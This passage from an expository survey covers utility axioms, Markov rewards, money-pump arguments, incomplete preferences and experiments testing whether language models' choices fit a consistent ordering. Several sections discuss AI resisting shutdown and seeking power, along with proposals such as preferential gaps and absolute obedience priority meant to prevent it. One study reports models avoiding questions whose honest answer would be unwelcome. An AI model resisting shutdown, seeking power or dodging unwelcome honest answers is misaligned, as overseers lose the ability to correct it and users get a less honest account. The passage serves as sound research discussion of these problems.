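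Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences this requires. They start from a ranking of *histories* (the sequences of observations and actions an agent might go through) and of gambles over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, it always produces a gamble over histories that is at least as good. When the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and designers could reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, whereas the standard kind, a *Markov* reward, depends only on the latest step.

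Markov rewards need a fifth axiom. Take a step t and two possible futures, A and B. Putting t before both futures must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which does not depend on the futures:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

If the empty history has utility 0 and r(t) is the utility of t alone, then u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Applying this equation repeatedly gives the utility of a history as a sum of rewards, each *discounted* by the factors of the steps before it. Bowling and colleagues proved that such rewards and discounts exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

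The fifth axiom fails if an early step reverses the ranking of what follows. Ines might prefer a day at a museum to a day at the beach, but prefer the beach if she spent the previous day at a museum. To represent her preferences, the factor would have to be negative. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that an undiscounted sum needs an even stronger condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent a goal that leaves some outcomes incomparable, because the axioms include completeness.

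### A task that no standard reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state includes only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

To see why in a smaller case, suppose the assistant books an outward and a return journey, each with carrier A or carrier B, and Ines wants the same carrier both ways. The reward for each booking depends only on the leg and the carrier. Together, the two matching trips include four rewards, one for each combination of leg and carrier. The two mixed trips include the same four, so their combined total is the same. The matching trips therefore cannot both score higher than both mixed trips, even with a fixed discount on the return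 leg's reward.

Ines's goal is consistent, and she could rank all four trips without a cycle or a gap. But the reward for the return leg does not depend on the outward carrier. The designers can reward a match if they include that carrier in the description of the assistant's situation. Recording the whole history would always allow such rewards, but the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning becomes impractical. The designers could also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of policies that involve no random choices.

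Abel and colleagues found such tasks even when they drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of these sets. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or shows that none exists. Designers need to know the environment because a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward function works in both.

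## Whether an agent without a complete, transitive ordering can be exploited

Almost every result so far concerns agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. A common argument that capable agents will have such preferences is that otherwise someone could keep taking their money and giving them nothing in return. Philosophers call such a scheme a *money pump*, and the money pump index for shopping records is named after it.

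### Three trades and a loss

Suppose Ines prefers the train to the flight, the flight to the coach, and the coach to the train, and in each case would pay €5 to get the one she prefers. She has a train ticket, and a trader makes her three offers.

| Offer | Ines gives | Ines gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train ticket and €5 | Coach ticket | €5 |
| 2 | Coach ticket and €5 | Flight ticket | €10 |
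| 3 | Flight ticket and €5 | Train ticket | €15 |

Ines has her original ticket back, is €15 poorer, and would accept the first offer again. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each of three contract changes, the last of which restores the original contract.

This version works only if Ines treats each offer as the last. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers in advance, and that the trader leaves as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with the train and €15 poorer. Refusing the second would leave her with the coach and €5 poorer, which she prefers. She therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second, paying €5 for a trip she likes better than the one she started with.

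Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that works on people who reason backwards, in which the trader asks for the money first. Ines again holds a train ticket and knows all the offers in advance. The trader first offers to leave at once if she pays €5. If she refuses, she can swap the train for the flight, and if she refuses that too, she can swap the train for the coach. She could keep the train ticket for free by refusing every offer, but she would accept the last swap because she prefers the coach to the train. The second offer is therefore a choice between the flight and the coach, and she would take the flight. That makes the first offer a choice between the flight and the train at a cost of €5, so she pays €5 for a ticket she already has. A longer series of such offers could cost her more than a million euros.

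### What the pump assumes

An agent can be exploited only if someone makes it the right offers. Gustafsson's argument requires only that such a trader could exist, because he wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and he takes paying for something one could keep for free as evidence of that. Predicting how an agent will behave also requires knowing whether it will meet such offers. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can exploit actual language models this way. A money pump in a shopping record is also weaker evidence of exploitability than the name suggests. Under the definition in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024), only shoppers who value every euro equally are sure to avoid one, so some shoppers with a complete, transitive ordering appear exploitable.

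The agent also has to know the whole series of offers. If the trader knows more than Ines, her loss may show only that she was badly informed. Her preferences have to stay the same throughout, and she has to be willing to pay at least a little for what she prefers. The outcome descriptions have to include everything she cares about. If she hated being cheated, "the train for €5, when I could have kept it for free" would be a different outcome from "the train for €5", and she might refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake.

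The most disputed assumption, which Gustafsson makes, is that an agent's choice should depend only on the options still open, not on those it has already turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent could look at the full series of offers, choose a plan and carry it out. Ines could decide to refuse every offer and then do so. But when offered the coach, she would have to keep the train despite preferring the coach. Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against one's preferences in this way, and adds that if she changes her preferences to escape the pump, the argument has succeeded. This is a good answer for cyclic preferences, because Ines can keep her money only by acting against a preference in the cycle or abandoning one.

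Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that cycles of strict preference are only one way to violate transitivity. Ines violates it in another way if she is indifferent to ten minutes of sleep but would pay €5 to take the 7:20 flight instead of the 7:00. Gustafsson turns such preferences into a cycle by adding small costs. If Ines is truly indifferent between two flights, a €1 surcharge on one makes her prefer the other. She therefore prefers the 7:00 to the 7:10 with a €1 surcharge, and prefers that to the 7:20 with a €2 surcharge. But she also prefers the 7:20 with a €2 surcharge to the 7:00, which completes the cycle. The method fails if a €1 surcharge leaves her undecided, in which case her preferences are incomplete.

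### From money pumps to predictions about AI

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that a system's choices must maximize expected utility unless it has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for no benefit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote that many theorems support the same conclusion, like "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". The argument is strongest for systems that somebody keeps improving. Resources help with almost any goal, so the system or its designers would have a reason to remove any habit that wastes them, and training would tend to remove it too. The conclusion matters for safety because many people expect a capable maximizer of expected utility to seek power and resist shutdown.

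Gustafsson's book gives the most careful version of the supporting arguments, though it is about what rationality requires and makes no predictions about AI. He gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both. So by his reasoning, a trader could exploit the employer who limits the average fare, provided the employer's preferences are complete and transitive.

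Thornley (2023) reviews the results that people usually cite and replies, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that no theorem proves what Omohundro and Yudkowsky need. By a *coherence theorem*, he means one proving that an agent risks choosing a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards unless its choices maximize expected utility.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
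|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy certain axioms | They do not mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose | They do not restrict preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It mentions neither losses nor preferences |
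| Complete class theorem | If no other policy is at least as good in every circumstance and better in some, a policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley found that Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity.

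A commenter replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible switch between situations, and no loop of switches makes it pay a positive total. Then if the agent would pay to switch from A to B and from B to C, it would not pay to switch from C to A. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only strict cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the commenter acknowledged, because it gives the agent a price for every switch. The two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left an assumption unstated.

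Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also concludes that the argument fails. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper lists three claims that a prediction of AI behaviour would need: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what such a maximizer will do. Thornley objects to the second. The first is not obvious either, because removing every conceivable vulnerability takes effort, and most trades that would exploit these vulnerabilities may never come up.

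### Indifference and incomparability

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always has to choose something. An agent that tosses a coin between options A and B may be indifferent between them, or it may not rank them at all. Philosophers distinguish these cases by introducing A+, a slightly better version of A. An agent that is indifferent between A and B must prefer A+ to B. An agent that prefers A+ to A but ranks neither of them against B has a *preferential gap* between A and B.

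Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who cannot decide between them would probably still be undecided if the egg came with a dollar bill, although the egg with the dollar is clearly better than the egg alone. No utility function represents these preferences, because they are incomplete.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) say that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and complain that the standard theory offers people who have them no advice except that they are irrational. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires only that no cycle of preferences contain a strict preference, which is the congruence axiom applied to preferences instead of choices.

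### A pump for preferential gaps

Suppose Ines has no preference between taking the train and flying, and would still have none if either cost €5 or €10 more. She holds a train ticket. A trader offers to swap it for a plane ticket, and then offers to swap it back for a €5 fee. Her preferences don't rule out either trade, but if she makes both, she will have paid €5 to end up with the ticket she started with.

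But Ines might just as easily refuse and keep the flight. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor money pump, since the trader may end up only exchanging one ticket for another. He therefore designed a series of four offers in which caution leads Ines to pay. She knows all four in advance, and the trader leaves as soon as she accepts one.

1. Pay €5 and keep the train ticket.
2. Pay €10 and keep the train ticket.
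3. Swap the train for the flight at no cost.
4. Swap the train for the flight and pay €5.

If she reached the fourth offer, she might accept it, because she has no preference between the free train and the flight with a fee. So if she refuses the third offer, she risks paying €5 for a flight she could have had for free, and she can't get anything she prefers to the free flight. A cautious person would therefore accept the third offer. This makes the second offer a choice between the train for €10 and the free flight, and she might take either. So if she refuses the first offer, she risks paying €10 for the train instead of €5, and again she can't get anything she prefers. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays €5, although refusing all four offers would have cost her nothing.

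### Never choosing worse than what one turned down

Thornley's answer is that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it previously turned down. In the two-step pump, Ines gives up the free train for the flight, so she will not later accept the train with a fee. In the four-step pump, if she turns down the free flight, she will not accept the flight with a fee, so she will keep the free train. Likewise, if she refuses to pay €5 for the train, she will not pay €10. Refusing the first offer is no longer risky, and she can end up with either the free train or the free flight.

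The rule never forces Ines to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can reason backwards. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and she prefers A to B. The rule excludes B, which would force her to act against a preference only if she preferred B to C. By transitivity, she would then also prefer A to C, so she would have foreseen that B and C were both worse than A and taken A.

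The same rule can require someone with cyclic preferences to act against a preference, which it never requires of someone whose preferences merely have gaps. In the pump where the request for money comes first, Ines reaches the choice between the coach and the train only after turning down the flight, which she prefers to the coach. The rule therefore saves her €5 by requiring her to keep the train, although she prefers the coach.

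Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, which tells an agent to follow its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He admits that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does. When Ines faces the fourth offer, the free flight is no longer available, and Gustafsson sees no reason why her earlier refusal of it should affect her choice between two options she does not rank. The 2024 paper *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* supports Thornley's position and concludes that rational agents need not maximize expected utility.

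This disagreement about rationality matters less for artificial agents, because designers could build the rule into a booking assistant even if Gustafsson is right that Ines would do nothing irrational by ignoring it. A capable agent with gaps in its preferences would also have a reason to adopt the rule itself, since it prevents losses without requiring any unwelcome choice. To follow the rule, the assistant needs a record of what it has turned down, so one that started each session with an empty memory could still lose money. Its choices would also depend on what it had already refused as well as on the current options. Offered the free train or the flight with a fee, it might take either, but if it had already refused the free flight, it would take the train.

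### Would such an agent fill in its own gaps?

An agent that avoids bad trades can still miss good ones. Suppose Ines could swap her train ticket for the flight, and then swap the flight for the same train with a free meal. If she trades only when she prefers what she is offered, she will keep the plain train ticket and miss the meal.

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such missed gains give an agent a reason to complete its preferences. In their example, two friends share a pizza and change the topping only if both want to. One likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. The other likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but do not rank anchovy against either. The first friend would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the second would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

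Both friends can gain by making a deal before any offers arrive. Each agrees to give up his veto with a certain probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they eat anchovy as often as before. They then eat mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell argue that once the friends have made every deal of this kind, a utility function can represent their joint preferences, and that a single agent with similar gaps in its preferences would gain by committing itself in the same way. They list several weak points, including that the friends have to agree on how likely each offer is. The friends also look far ahead when they make the deal but only one step ahead when they trade.

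The last point seems to refute the claim that the agent itself would want the change. If it can see that accepting anchovy will let it swap to pepperoni, it can plan to make both trades. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a rule for doing this. At each step, the agent picks a plan that is not worse than any other plan still open to it and was not worse than any earlier alternative. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have followed, even when chance events affect the outcome. Under this rule, Ines would either keep the flight or go on to the train with the meal.

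An agent that cannot look ahead would miss the gain without knowing it, and so would have no reason of its own to change. Its designers or its training would have to change it, a possibility that Wentworth and Lorell mention. Training might well fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, but whether it does depends on the training method and the choices the agent faces, and none of these arguments shows that it will or won't.

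### Would it behave as if its preferences were complete?

Wentworth also objected that Petersen's agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on acts exactly like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it prefers the hay, and it might go to the water next time. If preferences are defined by behaviour, the two sides are partly talking about different evidence. A single journey always fits some complete ordering, but repeated fresh starts can reveal that the ordering is incomplete. For example, Ines would sometimes choose the flight over the train and sometimes choose it over the train with a meal, but she would never choose the train over the train with a meal.

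Unexpected offers cause more trouble. Suppose Ines gives up a €40 train ticket for a flight, thinking that no more offers will come, and the trader then offers to swap the flight for the same train ticket at €45. The rule makes her keep the flight, as if she preferred it. Petersen proves that this effect is limited, at least when no chance events are involved. If the options fall into groups that Ines can rank within but not across, such as trains and flights, the rule always lets her choose among at least as many options as there are groups. She could still choose either the best train or the best flight, however many offers she has turned down.

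### Gaps as a safety feature

Thornley wants to use such gaps to build agents that do not resist being shut down. The agent would rank outcomes with the same shutdown time, so it could still do useful work, but it would have a gap between any two outcomes with different shutdown times. It would then have no reason to give anything up to make shutdown come earlier or later. Petersen explains that an agent with complete preferences would prefer some shutdown times to others, and so would have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Wentworth worried that an agent with gaps might still settle on a plan that involved pressing the button or blocking it. Petersen agreed that gaps alone are not enough, and said that the other conditions in Thornley's proposal are meant to prevent this.

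*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes another solution to the shutdown problem, which is to give obedience to a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could outweigh it. The agent's preferences would then violate continuity, because it would not accept even a tiny chance of disobeying in exchange for a better result on its other tasks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the theorems behind the problem do not show shutdown to be as hard as some believe, because they leave out what an agent learns from being told to shut down. An agent that cared about human preferences would take the order as evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and would also mind disobeying it. The paper acknowledges that its opponents could reply by assuming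 an agent that does not care what people want.

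## Whether language models' own choices fit an ordering

The arguments about money pumps concern how a capable agent should choose, or would learn to choose, but researchers have also tested how language models do choose. *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The model divided budgets between two goods in four kinds of decision, about risk, time, other people and food. According to Andrews, its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people had scored in comparable experiments.

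Those answers fit a utility function almost perfectly, but so would the answers of a model that always spent half its budget on each good, which would satisfy the generalized axiom at any prices. With two goods, the generalized axiom is no stricter than the weak axiom. Andrews considers the tests strong enough for their original purpose but recommends richer ones, since a model's answers cost so little to collect. Testers would need more budgets as well as more goods, because Crawford and Tian's results imply that extra goods alone make the test easier to pass. GPT-3.5's performance also depended on how the questions were framed, a problem that recurs in nearly all the later work.

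### Transitivity and the expected-utility axioms

Later tests mostly use pairs of options instead of budgets. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) examined ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that their choices were generally transitive. The only violations came from the chat versions, which developers train further to follow instructions. So further training doesn't necessarily make choices more consistent, though the arguments about exploitation might suggest that it would.

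*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether five newer models apply one ranking of moral principles. Each model faced 12 sets of short scenarios, covering six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. A ranking fitted a set if, for every pair of principles, the model was more likely to choose the higher-ranked one. A ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets by this standard, but only eight when the model had to choose the higher-ranked principle at least 90% of the time. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2. Even GPT-5.2 met the looser standard in only 10 of its 12 sets.

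In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For transitivity, they asked about sets of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of the $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch from the sure money to the gamble once and never switch back. For independence, they mixed the same third outcome into both options and checked whether the choice changed.

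In every model family tested, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more often than those that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning are a poor basis for economic experiments. But in the questions on continuity and independence, they told the models to maximize their monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating averages correctly, whatever its attitude to risk when given no goal.

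To test completeness, Tak and colleagues asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and recorded a failure if the model changed its answer or said it could not decide. This test can't distinguish a model that always picks the first option from one that accurately reports a real preferential gap, because both fail. A model that has no view also passes if it happens to name the same option both times.

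### Betting against a model's answers

If a model's choices form a cycle, a trader can design a money pump for it. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues, in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), constructed money pumps from models' intransitive rankings and Dutch books from their inconsistent probabilities. Dutch books are sets of bets that together guarantee the model a loss. These results show that the models' separate answers are exploitable, but a model that could see the whole series of trades might still refuse a trade, as Ines does when she reasons backwards.

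In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the size of such losses for probabilities. They asked 15 models how likely a share price was to move by various amounts the next day, using a fresh session for each question. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The last figure should be the sum of the first two, 78.33%. At the model's odds, a bettor could buy bets that pay €1 on each of the first two events, sell the model a bet that pays €1 on the third, and keep 3.34 cents whatever happened.

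Andrews and Sarkar used a linear program to find the best set of bets against each model. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model and 20% for the least. Adding irrelevant details to the question could raise the profit tenfold, and even useful information such as a news headline made the probabilities less consistent. Nobody could place these bets, so the profits only measure inconsistency in the models' beliefs, not in their preferences. A model could rank every trip consistently and still give probabilities of a rail strike that don't add up, although both its rankings and its probabilities must be consistent for it to maximize expected utility.

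### From stated preferences to chosen tasks

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues report in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) that the more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Andrews adds that the larger models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms, but that some of the goals their answers implied were unappealing.

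In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) repeated these forced choices with systematically varied details and concluded that the earlier claims of coherence may have been too strong. Models did better with time to reason, as they had in the tests by Tak and colleagues.

A model's stated preference for a kayak has no consequences, because the model will never receive one. Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models from ten companies perform the tasks they chose. A model wrote the letter of its choice on the first line and then had to start work. In one experiment, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 numbers to Roman numerals. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, both drawn from a set of 200 modelled on the website Quora. In the third, it chose between pieces of professional work from GDPval, a benchmark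 that covers 44 occupations. Wang and colleagues cut the professional work off after about a page to save money, but the models didn't know this would happen.

Among tasks with answers of the same length, models were more likely to pick the short version of a tedious task than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred technical work to real estate. Their favourite questions, such as what is so special about fungi, were ones that Wang and colleagues had written to match what models produce when told to write about anything they like.

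Wang and colleagues measured consistency by checking whether a model's choices formed a cycle among every three tasks it had compared in pairs. Three pairs allow eight patterns of choice, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. More capable models produced fewer cycles. For the Quora questions, the correlation between a general index of capability and the logarithm of cycle frequency was −0.67.

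Some of this trend reflects the order of the options. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever professional task came first by 257 to 1, other things being equal. Because the order was random, a model that always takes the first option is in effect choosing at random, which produces many cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation for questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60. For professional work it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

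Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever causes them. That is the right approach for testing whether an ordering fits a model's choices. But with all 20 included, the professional tasks provide little evidence that more capable models have more settled preferences about the work itself, since the weaker models may just have been worse at ignoring the order in which the options were presented. Reasoning seems to reduce this position bias, which on professional work averaged the equivalent of odds of about 2 to 1 for models that reasoned and 11 to 1 for those that did not.

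The most capable models in the experiment were GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Extrapolating the trend suggests that the newer models would produce even fewer cycles.

### Consistent about content, sensitive to presentation

Buchanan and Foster (2026) separated the two kinds of consistency more directly in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

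When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, every model was more likely to choose it. Transitivity held in at least 95% of the relevant triples for 11 of the 12 models, and in 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. All 12 were risk-averse, though the estimated strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold.

The models were much less consistent about features that should not matter. Buchanan and Foster gave them a choice between two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. A model choosing only on content would pick each letter half the time, but nine of the 12 gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than each of the other two also changed the odds between those two, which violates the constant-ratio condition. On Buchanan and Foster's index, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored about 0.5, which corresponds to the odds changing by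 a factor of three, and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

The odds can change without changing which option is more likely, and Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' orderings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. They also consider the bias towards one letter harmless when the two portfolios are identical, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

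However, the high transitivity scores describe choices corrected for order, because Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the log-odds. Suppose a booking assistant picks the train 99% of the time when the train is listed first, but only 10% of the time when the flight is. The average ranks the train higher, but the trip Ines gets usually depends on which is listed first. Biases this large would matter less when one trip is far better than the other. But travel sites often show several trips that are almost equally good, and a carrier could then win her booking by being listed first.

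### Medical decisions and self-reports

A model may also be unable to describe the preferences that its choices imply. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or childhood illnesses. For each patient, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate session, it estimated the probability that the patient had the illness.

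Yamin and colleagues used both pieces of information to estimate how bad each kind of error was, judging by the model's choices. For example, if missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is not an option, the model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 10%. At exactly 10%, the two choices are equally good, because a false alarm is nine times as likely as a missed illness but only one-ninth as bad. The estimates come from a random utility model like those used for reward models, so they show only how many times worse one error is than another.

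Yamin and colleagues then calculated the best decision for each patient under the fitted costs and checked how often the model's decision matched it. They did the same with the model's stated costs.

| Model | Match with self-reported costs | Match with fitted costs | Match with refitted costs, probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24–28% | 82% | 87–90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99–100% |
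| Llama 4 Scout | 55–60% | 61% | 85–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32–41% | 73% | 95–99% |

The self-reports did worse for every model, usually because they overstated how much worse it is to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of patients in general made no consistent difference. A hospital would therefore learn more about how a model weighs these errors from the model's decisions than from its self-reports.

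This comparison favors the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to explain the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in certain settings. A very low cost of deferral easily explains those decisions, so they provide little information about the other costs.

The last column gives the results when the question included a probability, either the model's own earlier estimate or the true one. The models' choices then fitted a set of costs much better. But the costs were different from before, and the models acted as if deferring had become more costly. When GPT-5 with high reasoning received its own estimates, its decisions matched the new costs in every case. So an agent can be perfectly consistent within each test and still have different preferences in two tests that should be equivalent.

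### Preference, role or artefact

The Bradley–Terry method produces scores for any set of choices, including random ones, so fitted scores alone are not evidence of a preference. Buchanan and Foster also point out that a model computes a number for every possible answer to a single question, so its ranking within that question must be transitive. Only comparisons across separate questions can show whether the model has an ordering.

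The design of an experiment can also create parts of a ranking. Wang and colleagues divided their questions into 20 groups and had models compare questions only within a group. Models never chose between questions from different groups, so the relative scores of those questions depend on the fitting method's penalty on large scores. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring cycles and strength only within groups. Forcing a model to choose between A and B can also make it appear to have a view when it has none.

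A model's preference ranking can be real but belong to a role that the question prompts it to play. Tak and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, whether it preferred $20 or $30. In its written reasoning, the model wavered between taking the larger sum and saying it was indifferent because an AI cannot receive money, and it repeatedly tried to guess what the user was testing. It settled on "Indifferent" but then answered $30. When instructed to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Acting out emotions changed its ranking much more than its compliance with the axioms, which fell only modestly.

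Wang and colleagues doubt that roles explain all their results, because developers train models to be helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant would not avoid tedious work. This counts against the assistant role, but a model could also have learned to dislike tedious work by imitating people who complain about it in its training text. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the models from before their assistant training.

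A stable preference should also predict what a model does in new circumstances. Yamin and colleagues' results on this are mostly discouraging. They used each model's original costs to predict how much its decisions would improve if it were given the true probabilities, and the predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvement. Their predictions of the effect of telling a model which costs to use were better, with a correlation of 0.56, though models often moved only part of the way to the new costs or overshot them. Wang and colleagues cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried using models' preferences as incentives to work harder and found no reliable effect.

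The evidence supports preference orderings that are specific to a model, a type of task and a way of asking. Such an ordering helps a tester predict a booking assistant's choices if the tester can keep the assistant's instructions the same. But it is weak evidence that the model has lasting goals of its own, which the predictions about power-seeking AI require.

### Penalizing inconsistency in training

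Andrews proposes penalizing a model during training for inconsistent answers to invented problems, and his proposal covers beliefs as well as choices. Besides the efficiency index and the graded test for expected utility, he suggests penalizing the profit from the best Dutch book against the model.

The case for these particular penalties is that, by the theorems behind them, the penalty for a set of budget problems is zero if and only if some utility function explains all the answers. Most benchmarks check only a few selected properties, which does not guarantee that such a function exists. A zero penalty guarantees this only for the problems in the set, so Andrews suggests having a second model search for problems that the first one fails.

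Andrews would also present each problem in several wordings and orders, and count inconsistent answers as violations. This would test directly for the position biases that Wang and colleagues found. But he recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of problems and testing consistency only within that batch, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. A model could then earn a perfect score with a different ordering for every role. This matters in practice because Wen (2025), which Andrews cites, found that giving models roles such as economist or biotechnology expert made their choices substantially less consistent.

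Andrews ran no training experiments, but *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) takes up that task for Dutch books, with an opponent that can learn to bet against the model. Other studies also provide evidence that training can change these properties. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its probabilities also became more consistent, without being trained for consistency. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to have a specific attitude to risk, and its later choices closely matched that attitude.

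Their method requires somebody to decide which preferences the model should have, while Andrews's penalties leave that open. He stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. If a booking assistant favours high commissions but its inconsistency sometimes leads it to book the trip Ines wants, the penalties might even make it worse for her. Andrews therefore intends the penalties to supplement other training, including training on human feedback.

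The penalties could also remove the preferential gaps that Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on. If an agent chose the train over the flight one day, and the next day chose the flight over the train with a meal, a test that pooled its choices would find a cycle and penalize the agent. To preserve an agent's gaps between shutdown times, designers would have to leave choices between those times out of the training problems.

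## Human choices that fit no single ordering

People, like language models, change their choices when a tester reorders the options or adds one. Some of these human choices are mistakes, but others make sense once we know the reason. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or go without. She goes without because taking it would be rude, but she would take an apple if the basket held two.

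The guest takes an apple from the larger menu but leaves the same apple when the other one is gone. This breaks contraction consistency and so the weak axiom. No relation explains both choices, just as none explained the robot that picked the flight from three trips but the train from two. Her behaviour still makes sense. Sen concludes that the idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

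The guest's case also differs from that of Luce and Raiffa's diner, who ordered steak only after learning that the restaurant also served frogs' legs. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) explains that the diner uses the menu as evidence about the kitchen, but could say what he wants (good steak) without mentioning the menu. The guest learns nothing from the second apple, and her rule against taking "the last one" can't be stated without referring to the menu.

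### Decoys, wording and delay

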